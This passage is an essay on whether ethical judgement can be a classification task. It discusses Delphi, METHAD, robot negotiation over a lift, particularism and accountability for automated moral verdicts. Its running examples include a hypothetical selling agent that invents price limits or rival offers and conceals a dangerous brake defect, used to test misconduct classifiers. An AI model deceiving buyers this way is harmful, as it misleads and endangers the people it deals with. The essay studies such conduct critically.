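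1. Bob's robot discloses that he is elderly. Alice grades that at 2 and her own conditions come to 4, so U is −2 and her robot refuses.
2. Alice's robot discloses her injury, and Bob's robot refuses.
3. Bob's robot adds that his flight is about to leave, which Alice grades at 5. U is now 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, and her robot lets Bob go first.

If both robots run out of conditions to disclose, they fall back on a fixed rule such as first come, first served.

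For the journal version, dated 2026, Memon and colleagues tested the system on two real robots with ten invented users. They ran each of the 45 possible pairs of users four times in an airport setting and four times in a hospital setting. The robots agreed in 77.8% of the airport runs and 73.3% of the hospital runs, and took 0.67 seconds on average. Each pair got the same result in all four runs of a setting, so these percentages correspond to 35 and 33 of the 45 pairs. Sixteen pairs got different results in the two settings. With the fuller profiles used in this test, Alice and Bob reached no agreement at the airport, and Alice went first at the hospital.

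All the outcomes matched those a researcher had worked out by hand from the profiles. This is good evidence that the software applies its rule correctly, but no real users have yet said whether the results seem fair. The researchers plan a study to ask them. The rule also favours people who grade selfishly. If Alice graded her own conditions as before and everything else at 1, Bob's last offer would come to 2 against her 4, and her robot would never give way to him.

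The method assigns no ethical label, so it has no false alarms or misses of the usual kind, but it does depend on the conditions being true. The robots can read a departure time from a boarding card, but users report their own injuries through an app. Someone who falsely claims a bad knee to get the lift is doing much the same thing as a seller who invents a rival offer, and the other robot has no way to check the claim.

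## Can ethical judgement be a classification task?

RobEthiChor's robots settle who takes the lift without calling any act right or wrong. Most of the other systems do attach an ethical label to conduct, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a program can do this properly. How far their objections reach depends on what the classifier's owner claims for it. If a classifier labels the false limit in move (b) unethical, the owner could be making any of these claims:

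| Claim about the classifier | What it implies about move (b) | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts a group's verdicts | most people in the group would object | ask more members of the group |
| It applies a stated rule | the company's code forbids false limits, and this is one | compare the message with the code and the seller's instructions |
| It knows what is right | the seller ought not to send it | no agreed test exists |

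What people tolerate, what a code allows and what is right can all differ. MBA students might tolerate false claims about a negotiator's limits that a company's code forbids, and possibly neither the students nor the company is right.

### Labels record opinions

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, use Delphi to criticise the whole practice of training models to output moral judgements. They argue that because training fits a model's outputs to its labels, its answers will at best match a poll of the people who supplied the labels, taken at the time they did so. They also argue that a moral judgement prescribes how people ought to act. A program that tells users "it's wrong" therefore sets norms, even if its developers only meant to describe opinion and nothing in its training makes those opinions right.

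Talat and colleagues compare this with an old contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and anyone could confirm it by weighing the animal. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because no measurement can confirm a moral judgement. The average opinion often reflects the status quo. Their example is hostility to Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe that a model trained on local judgements could inherit. Likewise, if most sellers in a marketplace saw nothing wrong with keeping quiet about defects, a classifier trained on their verdicts would label the silence about the brakes in move (e) acceptable.

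Disagreement causes a further problem. Jiang and colleagues presented the diversity of the judgements behind Delphi as a strength. Talat and colleagues reply that conflicting judgements are normal in a description of what people think, but a norm that contains them contradicts itself. An agent can't follow both Shell's idealists, who reject the false limit, and his poker school, which accepts it, because it has to either send the message or not.

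Some of Delphi's labels aren't clearly moral. It labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "it's bad", though this is unwise rather than unethical. An annotator could similarly mark the $300 opening price as "bad" because it might scare buyers away. Jiang and colleagues defend mixing moral and other judgments by citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. There may be no such line for politeness, but anyone building a misconduct detector needs annotators to distinguish a wrong from a poor sales tactic.

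In their 2025 journal account, Jiang and colleagues answer the main criticism by claiming only that Delphi predicts people's moral judgements, not that it prescribes a "moral truth". They don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the dataset they publish, and they say the model isn't ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements of many situations and looking for the patterns behind them. They also argue that learning from a large and varied set of examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing the rules would.

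This is a good defence of the first claim in the table, since predicting a poll is a coherent task. But Jiang and colleagues do not keep to that claim. To measure Delphi's social biases, they combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them. The researchers counted every contradiction as a sign of bias because they assumed that all groups should have all the rights. Most readers will share that assumption, but it didn't come from the annotators, so the test compares Delphi's answers with a norm instead of with the annotators' opinions.

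In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues found a similar slip in the first Delphi paper. Three of its authors had marked a selection of outputs as "approximately correct", including the claim that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, on which medical opinion is divided. If Delphi only predicts a group's verdicts, calling an output "correct" can only mean that the group would agree with it.

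The test of human rights also shows that a sentence can easily be read as either description or prescription. When the researchers changed the statements to "poor people should have the right to own property", disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been answers to whether poor people have that right in practice. Similarly, an annotator could read "sellers can exaggerate their limits" to mean that sellers get away with it or that they are entitled to do it.

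Rawls later changed his method so that principles of justice could correct people's judgements as well as the other way round. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar by combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Accuracy improved by 3.7% on morally charged situations devised to trip the model up, and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary examples. Because written rules can override the crowd's verdicts, the combined system no longer simply predicts those verdicts, and its owner has to defend the rules.

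### An ethics adviser without an answer key

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, their program that advises whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. They needed labels in a field where "objectively correct" solutions are rare, and they considered three sources. Court judgments depend partly on legal points that are irrelevant to ethics, and surveys of the public can't cover the detail in a clinical case. They chose the decisions of hospital ethics committees, and took their cases from published collections to reduce the influence of any one hospital or country.

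Some of the published cases had no stated solution, so the team's own ethicists filled in the decision a committee would most likely have made. These labels were therefore already predictions before the program was trained. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, Meier and Hein (2023) describe the aim as replicating what ethics committees typically recommend, and accept that the committees' decisions are not objective.

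METHAD is a network of 21 nodes, each with a meaning that a person can understand. Some represent facts about the case, such as whether the patient is capable of making the decision. Others represent three principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The nodes pass weighted values to each other until the values stabilise, and the output is a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly for it). With outputs of 0.5 and above counted as approval, METHAD's recommendations matched those of the textbooks and ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the others. The dataset had only 69 cases, and each test used about 23 of them, so the recommendations differed from the labels on about six cases per test.

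The researchers left out a fourth principle, justice, because countries distribute medical resources according to different theories and there is no consensus on which is right. The user has to decide whether a treatment is too expensive. METHAD's approval therefore covers the patient's interests and wishes but not whether the hospital should spend the money. This narrower question makes the label easier to defend, as long as users remember the limit.

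A marketplace could copy the approach by training a classifier on the decisions of its complaints board. The owner could then claim that a flagged message resembles messages that led the board to uphold complaints, and anyone with access to the decisions could check this. The board would be better informed than crowdworkers because it could ask the seller for evidence and have someone inspect the brakes. But like labels from buyers' feedback, its decisions would miss the lies that buyers never discover.

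### Reasons that change with the case

In most sales, a statement's being false is a reason not to make it, but that reason counts for little in Diplomacy, a game whose rules allow lying. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, take such examples as evidence that moral reasoning does not need principles, because a consideration that matters in one case may matter less, or not at all, in another. Generalists reply that a better principle covers both cases, for instance that people should not deceive anyone who hasn't agreed to a game of deception.

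Particularism seems to be a problem for classifiers because a trained classifier applies one fixed formula to every case. If the moral force of a feature depends on context in ways that no formula captures, the classifier will always get some cases wrong.

The simple weighted sum is clearly vulnerable. Let x be 1 if a statement is false and g be 1 if both sides have agreed to a game with bluffing. A weight of 3 on x adds 3 to the misconduct score whether or not there is a game. One extra term fixes this:

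s = 3x − 3xg + b

Outside the game, a false statement raises s by 3, but within the game it changes nothing. A neural network can learn an interaction like this from examples, without anyone writing the term. The particularist will answer that further cases will keep needing new exceptions, such as when one of the players is a child who agreed to the rules without understanding them.

Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people tell right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini tested this idea on cases of killing and letting die. Graff (2024) reports in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that Guarini trained a network on 60 college students' moral intuitions about a set of cases, and that it classified new cases "with some accuracy". Nobody had given the network a principle, so the result seems to support Dancy.

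Guarini did not think ethical judgement could be a classification task. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he uses simple recurrent networks, which take in a case one piece at a time and carry information forward from earlier pieces. He argues that people still need what he calls contributory standards, such as "killing someone counts against an act", which leaves room for self-defence to count in its favour. These standards are surveyable, meaning limited in length and complexity.

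Guarini's main reason is that people argue by analogy, and analogies come in degrees. An invented rival offer is quite similar to a false limit, since both mislead the buyer about what he has to pay. It is less similar to a lie about the brakes, which could injure him. Contributory standards express how two cases can be alike. He doubts that Dancy's version of particularism can explain why one comparison is closer than another. On this view, a network's success at classifying moral cases does not vindicate strong particularism, because standards could still describe how the cases resemble each other.

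Particularists who like neural networks also face a simpler difficulty. A trained network is itself a finite formula, although it is much too long for anyone to read. If no finite formula can capture morality, a network can't either. A particularist could still plausibly say that a network comes closer than a short list of rules, but then the dispute is about how many errors to expect.

When fully competent patients refused a treatment that would have helped them a great deal, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion, METHAD's output in favour of treatment was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. Many training cases paired large benefits and small side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the network had learned to weigh autonomy against the benefits. Most ethicists think a competent refusal should be decisive. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations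 of the cases in which autonomy was decisive.

The silence about the brakes has the same structure. Sellers may usually keep quiet about facts that would weaken their position, but a danger to the buyer overrides that permission. A classifier trained on several hundred sales, only three of which involved a dangerous defect, would probably learn to label silence as acceptable. Its builder could add examples of dangerous defects or write a separate rule for them.

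Particularism is only a small problem for a classifier that just predicts a group's verdicts, because it can learn from examples how people's judgements depend on context. If particularists are right, any stated rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. A company can accept this and apply the rule anyway, as legislators do when they set a speed limit. An owner who claims that a classifier correctly identifies what is right can't justify its errors in this way.

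### Noticing what matters

Someone has to notice that the crack in the brake matters before anyone can decide how much weight to give it. Graff calls this moral sensitivity, and defines it as the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. He draws on philosophers inspired by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum. They hold that no set of rules can fully capture the skill, that people acquire it through practice, and that it works more like perception than deduction.

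In Graff's main example, a healthcare robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether the robot should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking, and on whether his relatives are caring or overbearing. A rule about families that show appropriate concern would require further rules for recognising concern, which shows in tone of voice, in the frequency of visits and in countless other ways. Graff concludes that a program restricted to written rules will miss features that a sensitive person would notice.

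A neural network forms its own features from examples, so it does not need a list of them. Graff's objection to networks comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. People who learn from the same examples mostly continue them in the same way because they share a biology and an upbringing, which networks lack. A robot that learns to stop a patient on a gluten-free diet from buying bread may have learned to react to the shape of a loaf, in which case it would also stop him from buying gluten-free bread. The moral classifier that treated candy cigarettes like real ones may have made a similar mistake.

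Graff argues that moral situations are much harder to represent than images, since what matters may include memories that two people share. More training data therefore may not solve the problem the way it largely has for image recognition. New technology also keeps creating situations unlike those in the data. The medium of the examples can affect the labels too. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing.

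Another reply is that people make moral mistakes too. Graff accepts this, but thinks people are easier to correct. A friend can ask someone to imagine how the other person felt, and can usually tell from the response whether they understood. Graff argues that a network can only be retrained on more examples, in the hope that it generalises properly this time.

This last part quickly became outdated. Anyone can now ask a language model in plain words to consider the buyer's point of view, and it will give reasons. These responses are weak evidence of understanding, though, because a model can generate an apology and then make the same mistake in the next chat. A contrast set, like the one with the candy cigarettes, is a more reliable check. Graff thinks performance statistics are not enough to establish moral competence. Contrast sets still produce statistics, but they provide evidence about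 which features a model responds to, which a single accuracy figure does not.

He also concedes that a trained system could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do, but concludes that nobody could reliably know this in advance. His argument therefore gives an owner good reason not to claim that a classifier knows what is right, but it doesn't show that the classifier's verdicts are wrong.

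Howard and Muntean are more optimistic. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, they propose an agent that starts with data on how people typically behave and a set of dispositional traits. From these, it learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, given some background knowledge. They suggest training it by neuroevolution, in which a program generates many neural networks, keeps the best performers and varies them to produce the next generation. In a new situation, the agent is supposed to predict behaviour that is consistent with its training set.

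Their agent develops its competence from examples and dispositions rather than from a written code, which is fairly close to how Graff thinks people learn. But he considers consistency with the training set insufficient. If all the bread in a training set contains gluten, reacting to gluten and reacting to the shape of bread are both consistent with it. The choice of data also brings back the problem of opinion and rightness in a sharper form, because people often behave worse than they think they should. If sellers typically hide small defects while disapproving of the practice, an agent that learned from their behaviour could classify it as neutral, and one that learned from their judgements would classify it as wrong.

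Graff leaves room for machines where builders can list nearly all the relevant features and state without exceptions how each one matters. He expects this to be possible mainly in public decisions where personal relationships should play no part and officials need no discretion. His example is triage after a disaster, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees. As a warning, he cites the Dutch tax office, which falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. Several politicians and journalists attributed this partly to officials relying on checklists and algorithms and having too little freedom to judge individual cases.

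A sale between strangers partly meets these conditions. A marketplace could list nearly all the safety defects that a bicycle seller must disclose, but not all the ways of taking unfair advantage of a buyer who has just lost his job. Graff trusts rules more than learned patterns even in limited areas, so he would presumably prefer a program that checks the claim about the brakes against the seller's records to a network that judges it from past sales.

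### More than two categories

Even a classifier that noticed everything relevant would have to compress it into a label, and "ethical" and "unethical" leave a lot out:

| Invented case | What the two labels omit |
|---|---|
| An agent says the brakes are fine because the seller told it so | the claim is false, but the agent has an excuse |
| A seller whose limit really is $250 turns away someone who needs the bicycle for work | she may refuse, but has something to regret |
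| One seller overstates her limit by $10 and another lies about a cracked brake | on an idealist's standard both are wrong, but not equally |
| An agent asks buyers with foreign names for $290 and everyone else for $260 | each message is acceptable, but the pattern is not |

Using more labels helps only if the builder keeps them separate. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's seller had five labels, and Delphi's training data had a neutral class for matters of individual discretion. But for one of their accuracy scores, Jiang and colleagues merged Delphi's neutral class with the positive one because the boundary between them was often unclear. That score doesn't distinguish a seller who generously lowers her price for a student from one who is merely within her rights.

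A cut-off can also discard the degrees in a model's output. Meier and colleagues point out that if METHAD's output is 0.45 and the ethicists' label is 0.6, their test counts this as a disagreement. An output of 0.55 against a label of 1.0 counts as agreement, although the gap is three times as large. For a tactic near the boundary, such as a false limit, the average distance from the label would be more informative than the percentage of agreement.

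More detailed labels need more data. If a builder distinguished four degrees of wrongness and three possible answers each for excuse, intention and consent, there would be 108 combinations. A dataset of 2,000 messages would have fewer than 19 examples of each on average, and many combinations would have none. Separate classifiers for wrongness, excuse, intention and consent would need only 13 categories in total. The builder would then have to decide how to combine the four answers, for instance whether consent excuses a lie about safety. That decision is also an ethical judgement, but people can read and dispute it.

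The discriminatory prices are a harder case because no single message shows the discrimination, so even a perfect classifier of single messages would pass every message. A program could compare the average prices an agent asks of different groups, but this is closer to an audit than to classifying messages. A builder could also label each agent's whole record for a month, but a thousand sales by one agent would then yield a single training example, and the builder would need records from hundreds of agents.

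Intention and consent raise a different problem because they are often unrecorded. An annotator who sees only the chat has to guess whether the parties expected bluffing, and the label records that guess. A marketplace could avoid this by asking both sides beforehand whether they accept bluffing about price limits. If both freely agreed, misstating a limit in that sale would pass the test that Lax and Sebenius set for the poker analogy.

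It is unclear whether a software agent that makes up a rival offer intends anything. If the offer contradicts the agent's records, that is still reason enough to stop the message, as long as nobody treats the classifier's label as a measure of blame.

### Who answers for the verdict

When people judge each other, the person accused can ask for reasons and argue back. Talat and colleagues think that moral views improve through this kind of debate, and give the abolition of slavery as an example. A model trained on existing judgements takes no part in the debate. It is also unclear who is responsible for its verdicts. The crowdworkers can answer for the judgements they gave, but none of them judged this seller's message, and a model can't be held accountable. Some legal systems, including the European Union's, give people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect them, but that right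 is hard to use if nobody can explain why a decision was made.

For these reasons, Talat and colleagues call moral prediction models "unsafe at any accuracy". They prefer safety measures that need no moral reasoning, which they compare to seat belts. In the bicycle sale, the equivalent might be a form about the brakes that the seller has to complete before her agent can mention them, since this would work equally well whichever moral theory is correct.

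Their objection is strong against a classifier whose owner claims it can determine what is right, since a higher score on the same labels would not make the labels more authoritative. But the objection goes too far against more modest claims. If the owner claims to predict the complaints board's decisions, the seller can appeal to the board itself. If the owner claims to apply a company rule, the company has adopted that rule and can be held responsible for it.

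How the software words the verdict therefore matters. A message such as "our code forbids false price limits, and your instructions give $180" identifies the rule and the fact behind the flag, so the seller can reply that the figure is out of date or that the rule is too strict. If she sees only "unethical, 0.62", she doesn't know what to dispute or whose standard she supposedly broke.
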